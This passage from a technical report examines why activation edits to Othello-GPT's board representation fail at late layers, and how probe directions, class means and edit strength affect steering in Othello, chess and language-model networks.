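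In the sixth block, the trees explain more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Linear models fitted to the same features do worse, as expected if many neurons respond to combinations of tiles. Neurons that follow simple rules are most common in the sixth and seventh blocks.

The study then replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in the sixth and seventh blocks. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute to predicting moves.

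The study ran a finer test on each of the 60 playable tiles. It chose two three-tile patterns that make the tile a legal move, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. It then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, and compared positions containing only that pattern with control positions containing only the other.

| Effect on the move when its neurons are off | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
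|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

The contrast is larger for the 48 tiles outside the central 4×4 area, where the figures in the last row become 7.7% and 0.8%. But even in positions with the matching pattern, the network's top $N$ moves were still the legal ones 99.4% of the time. In one example, the score of D1 fell from 8.6 to 4.0 but stayed well above the scores of the illegal moves, which were about 2.2.

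The study concludes that other mechanisms also contribute to the predictions. This makes the failure of late edits less surprising, because the score of a legal move has several sources and can stay high when some of them are lost. An edit at layer 5 can still affect the rule-based neurons in both the sixth and seventh blocks. An edit at layer 6 can affect only those in the seventh, and an edit at layer 7 can affect neither group. Edits should therefore work partly at layer 6 and hardly at all at layer 7. The results of Hazineh and colleagues fit this expectation. In their saliency maps, edits at layer 6 generally moved the scores in the right direction, and they found that edits at layers 7 and 8 had no apparent effect.

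### When the moves are ready

The unembedding normally reads only the last layer, but a researcher can apply it to any layer to see which move would rank highest if the network stopped there. Nanda and colleagues did this for all eight layers. The last column of the table is calculated from their error rates.

| Layer | Top move illegal | Share of remaining errors removed by this block |
|---|---|---|
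| 1 | 21.5% | – |
| 2 | 15.2% | 29% |
| 3 | 11.2% | 26% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 29% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 38% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.1% | about 75% |

Applying the same unembedding to a network with random weights gave an illegal top move 85.6% of the time. In the trained network, the top move is already legal in 78.5% of positions after only one block. By comparison, picking an empty tile at random would give a legal move only about a quarter of the time in a mid-game position with 30 empty tiles and seven or eight legal moves.

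The sixth block is the first to remove more than half of the remaining errors, which fits where the rule-based neurons are. Some fifth-block neurons also seem to write move scores. Nanda at first thought several of them detected empty tiles, because their output vectors resembled the probe's "empty" directions. The output vectors matched the unembedding's vectors even better, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9.

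An edit at layer 5 works even though the top move there is already legal 95% of the time. The legal-move error measures the full set of legal moves, which is much harder to find than a single legal move. Suppose a position has eight legal moves, and each of the network's top eight is as likely to be legal as the first, with independent errors. All eight would then be legal in 67% of positions at layer 5, 89% at layer 6 and 97% at layer 7. The real figures are probably lower, because lower-ranked moves should be less likely to be legal. Late in the game, the network can also work out its moves before it has worked out the whole board.

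These rates may also understate how much information about legal moves the early layers contain. The network never applies the unembedding to their outputs, so they could hold this information in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. This hardly matters at layer 7, because the top move there is already almost always legal.

### Why the unembedding cannot work out the moves

After layer 8, only a normalisation and the unembedding remain. Under the rules of Othello, a linear map cannot compute legal moves from the tile states, so editing the board at that point cannot work in general. The proof is original to this report.

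Li and colleagues describe legality as an OR on top of ANDs. In their description, a move is legal if at least one line allows it, and a line allows it only if all its discs have the right colours. Suppose an empty tile $t$ has two discs in a row next to it in each of two directions, with an empty tile beyond each pair, and no other line makes $t$ legal. Let $a_1$ be 1 if the nearer disc in the first direction is theirs and 0 otherwise, and let $a_2$ be 1 if the farther disc is mine and 0 otherwise. Define $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the same way for the second direction. Then $t$ is legal if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1, or if $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both 1.

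A linear readout gives the tile a score of

$$S = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + w_3b_1 + w_4b_2 + c.$$

Four boards that differ only in these discs are enough for the proof.

| $(a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2)$ | Is $t$ legal? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Yes | $w_1 + w_2 + c$ |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Yes | $w_3 + w_4 + c$ |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | No | $w_1 + w_3 + c$ |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | No | $w_2 + w_4 + c$ |

The two legal scores add up to $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + 2c$, and so do the two illegal ones. If both legal scores were above some threshold and both illegal scores below it, the legal scores would have the larger sum, so no choice of weights can separate them this way.

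The legal-move error uses the top $N$ moves, so it doesn't require the same threshold on every board. We can extend the proof to rankings by adding a second empty tile $t'$ with four discs of its own.

| Discs around $t$ | Discs around $t'$ | Legal tile |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | $t$ |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | $t$ |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | $t'$ |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | $t'$ |

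The score of $t$ minus the score of $t'$ should be positive on the first two boards and negative on the last two. This difference is also linear, and the first two boards add up to the same eight numbers as the last two. The difference therefore has the same total over both pairs, which is impossible if it is positive on the first two boards and negative on the last two.

The final normalisation makes the readout not quite linear. It subtracts the average of the stream's 512 numbers, which is a linear step, and then divides by their spread. The division rescales all the scores in a position by the same factor, so their order stays the same apart from the effect of fixed offsets that the network adds afterwards. This factor is a single number for the whole position, so it can hardly supply the missing information about the lines around each tile.

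In practice, the stream at layer 8 also contains the finished move scores, which don't help the edit. Suppose an edit turns the farther disc in a line from "theirs" to "mine". If the nearer disc is theirs, $t$ becomes legal, and its log-probability should rise from about −11 to −2. If the nearer disc is mine, $t$ stays illegal, and its log-probability should stay near −11. But adding a fixed vector at layer 8 shifts the score of $t$ by the same amount in both cases, apart from the effect of normalisation.

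The proof doesn't rule out that an edit at layer 8 does somewhat better than no edit. If flipping a certain disc usually makes a certain move legal, an edit that always raises that move's score will be right more often than wrong.

### Why layer 7 is already too late

The proof doesn't apply to layer 7, because the eighth block still has an MLP. A single neuron can detect one complete line, since an AND only requires a weighted sum to pass a threshold. If each of these neurons raises the score of its move, one complete line is enough to score the move above the illegal ones, which gives the OR. There are 960 lines, counting every combination of a playable tile, a direction and a number of flanked discs. The eighth block has 2,048 neurons, enough to detect them all. Training could have produced a last block that computes the legal moves from the board at layer 7, but apparently it didn't.

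Hazineh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention heads of their eight-block network. They sorted the heads by which moves each one attends to. In the table, one row covers both the heads that attend to the player's own moves and those that attend to the opponent's.

| Percentage of heads in each block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player's moves | 62.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |
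| First move only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| One of the last two moves only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| Other | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

Through the sixth block, most heads follow one player's moves, which suits them to computing whose disc is where. After that, such heads are a minority. More than a quarter of the heads in the last two blocks attend only to the first move, which gives almost no information about the current board because it is one of four equivalent openings. Hazineh and colleagues also noticed that the later heads that still follow one player tend to attend only to recent moves.

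Hazineh and colleagues hypothesise from this that the board is largely final from layer 5 on, and that edits in deeper layers fail for this reason. But a final board should make edits last longer, because no later block would overwrite them. For the edits to fail, the later blocks must also have stopped using the board. Hazineh and colleagues also propose this, suggesting that the network mostly takes the information for its next move from the middle layers. The head counts can't confirm that later blocks stop using the board, because once the board is in the residual stream, an MLP can find the legal moves without any further attention.

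Edits at layer 7 may fail because the earlier blocks have already written the scores, and the eighth block responds to the edited board too weakly to outweigh them. Alternatively, the eighth block may use little of the board. Using more of it would have improved predictions little during training, since the scores the block receives are almost always right already. The study of rule-based neurons left the eighth block out of its replacement experiment because simple rules explained it poorly and it seemed to do "final output cleaning". This favours the second explanation, although neurons can use the board without following a simple rule.

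An experiment could distinguish between these two explanations by editing a tile at layer 7 and also removing the move scores already in the stream. If the eighth block then produced the moves of the edited board, the old scores must have been hiding its response. If it produced nothing sensible, it probably doesn't compute moves from the board.

A hidden second copy of the board is a less likely explanation. The rule-based study trained a linear probe at layer 6, removed the probe's directions from the stream and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the study describes as no better than random. This result also makes redundant linear copies a less likely reason that earlier edits are overwritten. A nonlinear copy could still exist.

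### Changing the whole stream

If the old move scores are the obstacle, a change that also transforms those scores should still work at layer 7. *MetaOthello* tests such a change, a rotation, in a network that learned both standard Othello and Iago, which is the same game with the move tokens shuffled. The study fitted the rotation to activations from matching games, pooled across all layers and positions. It then applied the rotation to new Othello games and compared the network's predictions with the correct Iago moves.

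The study measures success with

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel U)},$$

where $P$ is the ideal prediction, $Q$ the network's prediction and $U$ an even spread over all moves. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an even spread scores 0. Without the rotation the score was −2.9, because the network confidently predicted the Othello tokens. At layers 1 to 7, the rotation brought it close to 1.

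At layer 7, the stream contains a representation of the board, $b$, a set of move scores, $s$, and other information, $r$. A tile edit changes only the first part, while the rotation $\Omega$ changes everything:

$$b + s + r \;\to\; b' + s + r \qquad\text{or}\qquad b + s + r \;\to\; \Omega b + \Omega s + \Omega r$$

If C5 already has a high score as an Othello token, the rotation turns this into a high score for the token that means C5 in Iago, without the model having to compute legal moves again. The rotation could therefore succeed at layer 7 even if the eighth block ignores the board. Its success shows that a change at this layer can reach the output.

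At layer 8, the rotation works less and less well as a game goes on. *MetaOthello* attributes this to the rotation only relabelling the output, since it can't redo the earlier computation, which used Othello's tokens. This isn't fully convincing, because the two games have the same legal moves and the finished scores only need new labels. The study also suggests that a single rotation fitted to all layers fits the specialised late layers less well. That seems a better explanation, because later blocks can correct small errors from a rotation at an earlier layer, but no block comes after layer 8 to correct them. Fitting a separate rotation for layer 8 would test this explanation.

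The same study found a similar late cut-off for edits to another kind of information, which game the network is playing. Its network was trained on standard Othello and on NoMidFlip, a version in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Adding a direction for "this is NoMidFlip" at layer 5 shifted the predictions towards that game's moves, but adding it at layers 6 to 8 had little effect. As with the board, the network still represents this information at those layers, and a probe can read it about as well as at layer 5.

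*MetaOthello* also edits single tiles by adding probe directions, but it does so at all eight layers at once, with a strength of 5 that was not fully optimised. Directions from a probe trained on one game worked nearly as well in another game as directions from that game's own probe. As with the all-layer additions of Nanda and colleagues, we can't tell from these edits which layers matter, and the study leaves single-layer tile edits as an open question.

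DelFlank, one of its games, would be a good place to try these edits. A move in DelFlank is legal if the tile is empty and next to at least one of the player's own discs. If each tile scores 1 point for every neighbouring disc of the player's own, plus 8 if it is empty, every legal move scores at least 9 and every other tile at most 8. A linear readout could therefore find the legal moves, so the proof for Othello doesn't carry over. If edits at layer 8 failed in DelFlank too, the limits of a linear readout could not be the whole explanation.

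## How the effective layers shift with the stage of the game and the depth of the model

Hazineh and colleagues repeated their paired-game edits at every layer for games of different lengths. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. The researchers suggest that because so few continuations remain late in the game, the network might then rely only on "surface statistics", meaning patterns in the moves that it can use without tracking the board.

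### Edits early and late in the game

The way they measured success could produce some of this decline. The higher the cosine similarity already is without an edit, the less even a perfect edit can raise it, so equally good edits can look weaker at one game length than at another. Dividing the rise by the largest possible rise would correct for this:

$$\frac{\text{similarity after the edit} - \text{similarity before}}{1 - \text{similarity before}}$$

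Nanda and colleagues instead tested late positions with the legal-move error. They edited 1,000 positions after move 30 by adding probe directions at every layer. The average error was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit. This 94% reduction is close to the 96% for their flips over whole games. At most 56 of the 1,000 edits can have left a mistake, so the network still responds to the board in the second half of the game.

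A failure in the last few moves might not show up in an average over half the game, but it probably isn't a large one. If the cases are spread evenly over moves 31 to 59, about 345 fall in the last ten moves. Even if every error occurred there, the average error for those moves would be about 0.32, well below the baseline of 1.988, although the baseline for the last ten moves alone may be lower.

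The two results can both be right, because the edits cover different layers. If the network finds its late-game moves in the first three blocks, a single edit at layer 5 would come too late, but an edit at every layer would still reach those blocks. If the network instead finishes computing the board at a later layer in long games, later blocks would overwrite a single edit in the middle, but not one repeated at every layer. The network may also need the board less in late games but still respond to a strong enough edit. *MetaOthello*, which uses the same kind of addition, warns that editing all layers "may over-intervene".

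To decide between these explanations, one could flip single tiles in the released network, at each layer separately and at all layers together, keeping the total amount added the same, and compute the legal-move error for each stage of the game. If only the timing changes, the best layer to edit should change as the game goes on, while the error at that layer stays low. If the network relies less on the board, the error should rise even at the best single layer. If the decline comes from cosine similarity, the same layers should work equally well throughout the game. One could also remove the mine/theirs directions from the residual stream in late positions. If the predicted moves stayed legal, the network could do without disc colours there.

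Edits to other information can become more reliable as the game goes on. Baldwin changed the model's representation of whose turn it is at layer 1, which makes the later blocks compute a different board. This edit was particularly unsuccessful in the first several moves but worked consistently later, possibly because nobody can have passed in the first few moves, so the move number alone determines whose turn it is and contradicts the edit.

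In *MetaOthello*, the trend goes the other way. It took move lists legal in both standard Othello and DelFlank, and added a "this is DelFlank" direction at layer 2 or 3. This achieved about 75% of the possible shift towards DelFlank's moves early in the game, but only about 30% by move 30. It did almost nothing at layer 5, where the similar edit for NoMidFlip worked. The decline over the game may have little to do with how the network uses the board in ordinary games, because long move lists that are legal in both games are very rare in DelFlank. *MetaOthello* estimates that only about 19 of its 20 million DelFlank training games are still legal in both at move 10.

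### Whether the board or the moves come first

If the network works out the board and then the legal moves, the board should be correct at an earlier layer. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer in each position at which that layer's probe classified all 64 tiles correctly. They also applied the unembedding to each layer and found the first one at which the top $N$ moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones.

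In the first few moves, the board and the predicted moves are sometimes both right at the first layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorised these positions, since there are few openings. From about move 30, the predicted moves are sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this happens increasingly often towards the end of the game.

Some of this reversal would occur even if the network worked the same way throughout, because the two tests change in difficulty. The table uses plausible numbers of legal moves. It assumes that someone guesses the legal moves knowing only which tiles are empty, and that a probe reads each disc correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors.

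| Moves played | Discs | Empty tiles | Legal moves | Chance of guessing all legal moves | Chance of reading all discs correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 30 | 8 | 1 in 5.9 million | 71% |
| 50 | 54 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 252 | 58% |
| 55 | 59 | 5 | 3 | 1 in 10 | 55% |

Late in the game, knowing which tiles are empty is almost enough to find the legal moves, and the network has that information after the first block's attention. Reading the full board also gets harder as the game progresses.

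Nanda and colleagues tried two looser requirements for the board. The first was that only 90% of the tiles be correct. The second covered only the tiles that make each legal move playable. If A1 is legal because B1 is theirs and C1 is mine, for example, those three tiles are enough for that move. This leaves out the tiles that make other moves illegal, which the network would also need to rank the legal moves on top. Under both requirements, the legal moves still came before the board in some late positions, so requiring all 64 tiles to be correct can't be the whole explanation.

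The network may therefore have simpler rules for late positions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it could combine "empty" with features such as being on the border or being surrounded by the player's own discs. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found one possible mechanism in neurons that respond more to the move number than to the moves themselves. They call these *clock neurons* and suggest that they raise the scores of edge and corner tiles late in the game, when such moves are more often legal (no corner is legal in the first few moves). They had not yet worked out how the network uses these neurons, so the neurons' role in late-game predictions is still a guess.

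Nanda and colleagues offer two hypotheses about how such rules relate to the network's board representation. The network may contain several circuits for finding moves, only some of which use the board representation. Or it may make a rough prediction in the early layers and refine it once the board representation is available. Lin and colleagues show, with an example, that the network does revise its early results, at least for the board. One early rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" whenever a player has moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs. This is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and in those cases the correct state appears only in later layers.

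The end-game edits fit both hypotheses. They show that changing the board changes the moves, but they cover every layer, so they may also have changed the early predictions. A single edit at layer 5 would be more informative in positions where the predicted moves are already right at layer 3. If the final moves followed the edited board, that would show that the later blocks can change the early prediction. If the final moves stayed the same, the early prediction would be close to final, and the effective layers in those positions would be earlier than usual or not exist.

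### Why the probes get worse late in the game

The mine/theirs probes become less accurate towards the end of the game. The drop must be modest at the best layers, where the error averages about 0.5% over all positions. Even if all of that error occurred in the last ten of the 59 positions, it would average about 3% there, or two wrong tiles per board.

More discs mean more chances to get a colour wrong. There are 14 discs after 10 moves and 54 after 50, so an unchanged error rate per disc would produce almost four times as many wrong tiles. Plotting the error per disc instead of per tile would remove this effect.

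Passes may also contribute to the late decline in probe accuracy. Nanda and colleagues define "mine" by whether the move number is odd or even, so an unmarked pass reverses the label of every disc, and a probe that reads the board correctly is scored as wrong. Passes occur mostly in the endgame. Cao and colleagues determined whose turn it was by replaying the games and found nearly the same average accuracy, so passes cannot matter much overall, but they could still account for part of a small decline concentrated in the last moves. Recomputing the accuracy curve with Cao and colleagues' labels would settle this.

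Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network stops computing the full board because simpler rules are enough, or learned simpler rules because it struggles to compute the full board. There is some evidence for the first explanation. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained their own Othello network and found that linear probes read tiles that don't affect the next legal moves less well than tiles that do.

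They attribute this to how training shapes the network. Training on the error in predicting the next move directly improves the representation of tiles that affect that move. The representation of other tiles improves only indirectly, either because a later position will use the information (*pre-caching*) or because the network applies the same weights at every position (*circuit sharing*). To measure these influences, they repeated the training run with the data in the same order and added up how far each influence moved a tile's representation towards its final form.

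| Training signal | Tiles that affect the next moves | Other tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| All three | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. For tiles that don't affect the next moves, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching has a small positive influence.

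Both signals should weaken for much of the board as a game ends. If A1 is the only empty tile, the next move depends on A1 and the 21 tiles on its three lines, and the other 42 are irrelevant. There are also few or no later positions in which those 42 could matter. Rofin and colleagues don't compare stages of the game, so applying their work to the endgame is an inference, but it predicts the observed pattern, in which the board becomes less accurate while the moves stay legal.

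*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method. The study trained a network to predict moves on one million Othello games, then fine-tuned it to output the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. The study concludes that the network often recovers "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

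The predictions themselves don't get much worse late in the game. Cao and colleagues plot the cumulative probability of an illegal move, which reaches 7.1% by move 58. As they explain in their appendix, this is the chance of an illegal move at any point up to then. A constant rate of about 0.13% per move would reach the same level.

### Networks with fewer layers

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with one to eight blocks and one or eight attention heads per block. The share of their moves that were legal ranged from 94.9% for the smallest network to 99.9% for the best. Since even a single block does this well, it is less surprising that the early blocks of a larger network can produce good late-game moves.

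In the one-block networks, a linear probe can read most of the board, but edits to it don't steer the predictions. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks don't use the board to choose their moves. The experiment doesn't establish this, because layer 1 is the last layer, so an edit there reaches only the unembedding, which cannot compute legal moves from tile states. The MLP may have already used the board before the edit. Editing the stream between the attention heads and the MLP would allow the edit to affect the MLP's output, provided that a probe can read the board at that point.

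A network with four blocks and one head per block gave results similar to those of the full network, which has eight blocks with eight heads each. An editable board therefore doesn't require separate heads in the same block for the two players' moves.

This result also suggests that the effective layers aren't a fixed distance from the input. Layer 4 is in the middle of the eight-block network, with four blocks still to run, but it is the last layer of the four-block network, where an edit can no longer work in general. A network with fewer blocks must finish computing the board state and start using it sooner, or do both at once.

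At least one block has to follow the edit, but one was not enough in the eight-block network, where edits at layer 7 had no apparent effect. Editing a two-block network at layer 1 would show whether one block can ever be enough. That edit is also followed by a single block, but the smaller network lacks the six earlier blocks that could already have found the moves. If the edit worked there, the failure at layer 7 would be due to how the larger network divides up its work, not to a limit on what one block can compute.

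## Whether a failed edit is the fault of the layer or of the edit

In the explanations so far, an edit fails at a layer because later blocks overwrite the board there or no longer use it. But an edit can also fail at a layer whose board the network does use, because it moves the stream in the wrong direction, by the wrong amount, or at too few positions. The editing curves of Li and colleagues and of Hazineh and colleagues may therefore partly reflect how well their edits suited each layer. Most of the work that separates these possibilities uses other networks, so it is better evidence of how edits can fail in general than of why they failed in Othello-GPT.

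### Directions that read well and steer badly

Training picks the probe direction that best predicts the labels. Later blocks may respond to a different one. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this mismatch can arise in regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. The plainest kind, ordinary least squares, only minimises the squared prediction error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, by an amount $\lambda$. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the weight that the probe puts on each one is

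$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along it and $n$ is the number of samples. Without the penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get a large weight from a tiny covariance.

Suppose there are 8,000 samples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One direction is unrelated to the target and has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Chance alone gives it a covariance with the target of about 0.00011, and dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of 1.1. Another direction has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance is 1, its variance is 4, and its weight is 0.25. The irrelevant direction gets the larger weight. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, its weight falls below 0.0001, while the relevant direction's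 weight falls only to 0.19.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested such probes on two networks. One is a four-layer transformer that predicts the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on how probable each hidden state is, so they could compute exactly what the network should output after an edit. The other is the language model Llama-2-7B, in which they edited people's birth years by replacing the value of one person's activations along the chosen direction with the value from another person's. They compared the probes with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which trains a direction on the results of edits instead of on reading accuracy.

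| Network | Direction | Reading error | Editing error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe without a penalty is the most accurate for reading but the worst for editing. In Llama, editing with it gives the same error as making no edit. For the ridge probes, Emneby and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest editing error, and too large a penalty made the edits worse again.

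These reading errors were measured on the data the probes were trained on. On new data, the unpenalised Llama probe has a larger error than the ridge probe (0.38 against 0.28), so an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem. In the hidden Markov network, however, the unpenalised probe is still more than ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new data, and editing with it still does almost nothing. High held-out accuracy, which the Othello probes also have, therefore does not guarantee that a probe's direction can be used to steer the model.

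The edits differ in size as well as direction. In Llama, activations vary about 13 times less along the unpenalised direction than along the ridge direction, so swapping two people's values along the unpenalised direction changes the residual stream much less. Making edits of equal size along both directions would separate the effects of size and direction, although an edit far beyond the natural range could break the network in other ways.

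The same problem could affect edits that aim for a particular probe output. The shortest change that raises a probe's score $w \cdot x$ by $c$ has length $c/\lVert w\rVert$, so the larger the probe's weights, the smaller the change needed. Hazineh and colleagues edited the stream until the probe's output matched the target board. If their probes at layers 7 and 8 relied on directions with little variance, the edits there may have been too small to matter.

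There are reasons to doubt that this happened. The theory covers regression probes, while the Othello probes are classifiers. Training by gradient descent for a limited time also acts partly like a penalty, because it builds up weights slowly along directions with little variance. The best evidence is that Nanda's layer-7 directions worked in his edits at layer 5, so in that network they can steer when enough blocks follow.

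### Class means instead of probe directions

Another way to find a direction is to average the stream over all positions where a tile is "mine", do the same where the tile is "theirs", and subtract one average from the other. This difference of class means shows how the stream typically changes with the tile. It can differ from the probe direction, which is the combination of numbers that best tells the two cases apart.

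Suppose a number $a$ in the stream is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs", plus some interference from another feature, and a second number $b$ contains only that interference. The best probe reads $a - b$, which cancels the interference and recovers the tile perfectly. The class means differ by 2 along $a$ and by 0 along $b$. An edit of length 2 along the probe direction changes $a$ by only 1.4 and $b$ by −1.4. If later blocks read the tile from $a$ alone, the probe edit is too weak and also disturbs the other feature.

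Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, compared the two kinds of direction in a 48-layer transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Their test prompt gave an origin, a destination and one move, which took the taxi to an intersection next to the destination. At that move, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's true intersection and added the vector for another intersection that was also one move from the destination, but on a different side of it. The edit succeeded if the network's top prediction was the move from the new intersection to the destination.

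Editing with class means at layer 11 succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes. The same outcome never occurred without an edit, and it occurred in 8.0% of scenes when the edit used the vectors of random intersections. Editing with probe directions succeeded in at most 59.0% of scenes at any layer tested. Class means were also slightly more accurate for reading the position, at 99.7% at their best layer against 98.1% for the linear probe.

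The gap between 59% success with probe directions and 93% with class means may not come from direction alone. Beckmann and colleagues scaled the probe directions to the length of the stream, but used the class means at 1.5 times their natural length. That factor came from the best of 25 combinations of strengths they tried on the same 200 scenes. Success with class means ranged from 49% to 93% across those combinations, which is wider than the gap between the two methods. A similar search over strengths for the probe directions would make the comparison fairer.

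Class means are closely related to ridge probes. As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target. For a label with two values, that is exactly the difference of class means, since

$$\mathrm{cov}(x, f) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of samples with label 1 and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means. Class means are thus the extreme case of a penalised probe. They avoid the directions with little variance that can mislead an unpenalised one, but the Llama results suggest that a milder penalty can steer better still.

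Interference between features is probably worse in the taxi network than in Othello-GPT. The taxi network represents 4,516 intersections in a stream of 1,600 numbers, and each intersection's direction is on average only 48° from its nearest neighbour. The Othello board needs at most 124 of 512 dimensions. Building edits from class means instead of probes might therefore help less in Othello-GPT. This would be easy to check, but the Othello sweeps over layers used only edits built from probes.

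### Another way to write the board in Othello-GPT

One comparison does use Othello-GPT itself. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, made edits with the same kind of constrained probe as Cao and colleagues, with a vector $r_s$ for each tile and a vector $f_c$ for each state. The shared map turns the stream into a table of numbers $B$, and the score for state $c$ on tile $s$ is

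$$r_s^\top B\, f_c.$$

In the version they used for edits, each tile vector has 52 numbers and each state vector has two. To change a tile's state, they compute how $B$ should change,

$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top,$$

and use the pseudo-inverse of the linear map to turn this into a change to the stream. They compared this with simply adding the ordinary linear probe's direction for the new state.

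On 1,000 held-out cases, both methods brought the average number of wrong moves close to zero, even when they changed several tiles at once. The methods generally produce different vectors, because only the pseudo-inverse accounts for overlaps between the map's rows. Edits to Othello-GPT therefore seem to work despite some variation in how they are built, which makes it less likely that edits at some layers failed only because the direction was slightly off.

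Lee and colleagues edited the last position at every layer, so we cannot tell from their results whether either method works better at particular layers. They also tried ten strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for each test case, and every combination of strengths when they edited several tiles. If they kept the best result for each case, the low error means that nearly every case has some strength that works, which is easier to achieve than a single strength that works for all cases.

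### How hard to push

Edit strength matters a great deal in a similar network for chess. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of chess moves. They used a linear probe's directions to erase the piece that the network was about to move, then measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were legal without that piece. They tested strengths $\eta$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, on 500 games.

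After the first move, only a narrow range of strengths worked well. With a suitable one, such as 0.3, legal moves got 92% of the probability. The middle of the range depended on the move number $x$ and roughly followed

$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x},$$

which gives 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and about 0.3 from the fifth on. A single strength for the whole game can therefore be right at one stage and wrong at another. Davis and Sukthankar don't break these results down by layer, but the best strength could depend on the layer too.

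The stream is rescaled before each block, so a vector of fixed length has less influence where the stream is longer. If the stream has length 20 at layer 2 and 60 at layer 7, a vector of length 10 is half as long as the stream at layer 2 but only a sixth as long at layer 7. An editing curve made with that vector would fall in the later layers even if the network used the board equally at both layers.

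Researchers can match edit strength across layers by the length of the added vector, its share of the stream's length, the natural spread of values along the direction, or the change in the probe's output. These measures don't always agree. Testing a range of strengths at every layer and comparing each layer at its best would be most informative. Emneby and colleagues come close to this in Llama-2-7B, where they chose each layer's penalty by how well its edits worked. Birth-year edits worked best at layer 8.

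### Random and placebo directions

Any large enough change to the stream can change the output, so a successful edit needs to be compared with other changes of the same size. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) includes this comparison in a larger study of the chess network, with 498,058 edited positions. Adding a random vector of the same length as the probe edit left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe edit left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time.

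The probe edit also had the intended effect. Moves that were legal without the erased piece got 88.8% of the probability on average, compared with 41.0% with no edit. This is an easier test than flipping a disc in Othello. The network outputs the square a piece moves from before the square it moves to, so lowering the score of one square is often enough. The measure also doesn't require the network to find moves that become legal once the piece is gone.

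A random vector is a weak control because it probably doesn't correspond to anything the network represents. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) used a harder control when looking for a representation of absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. In an absolute pin, a piece can't move because that would expose its king to a bishop, rook or queen. A linear probe detected pins well, and edits along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of how good a position was.

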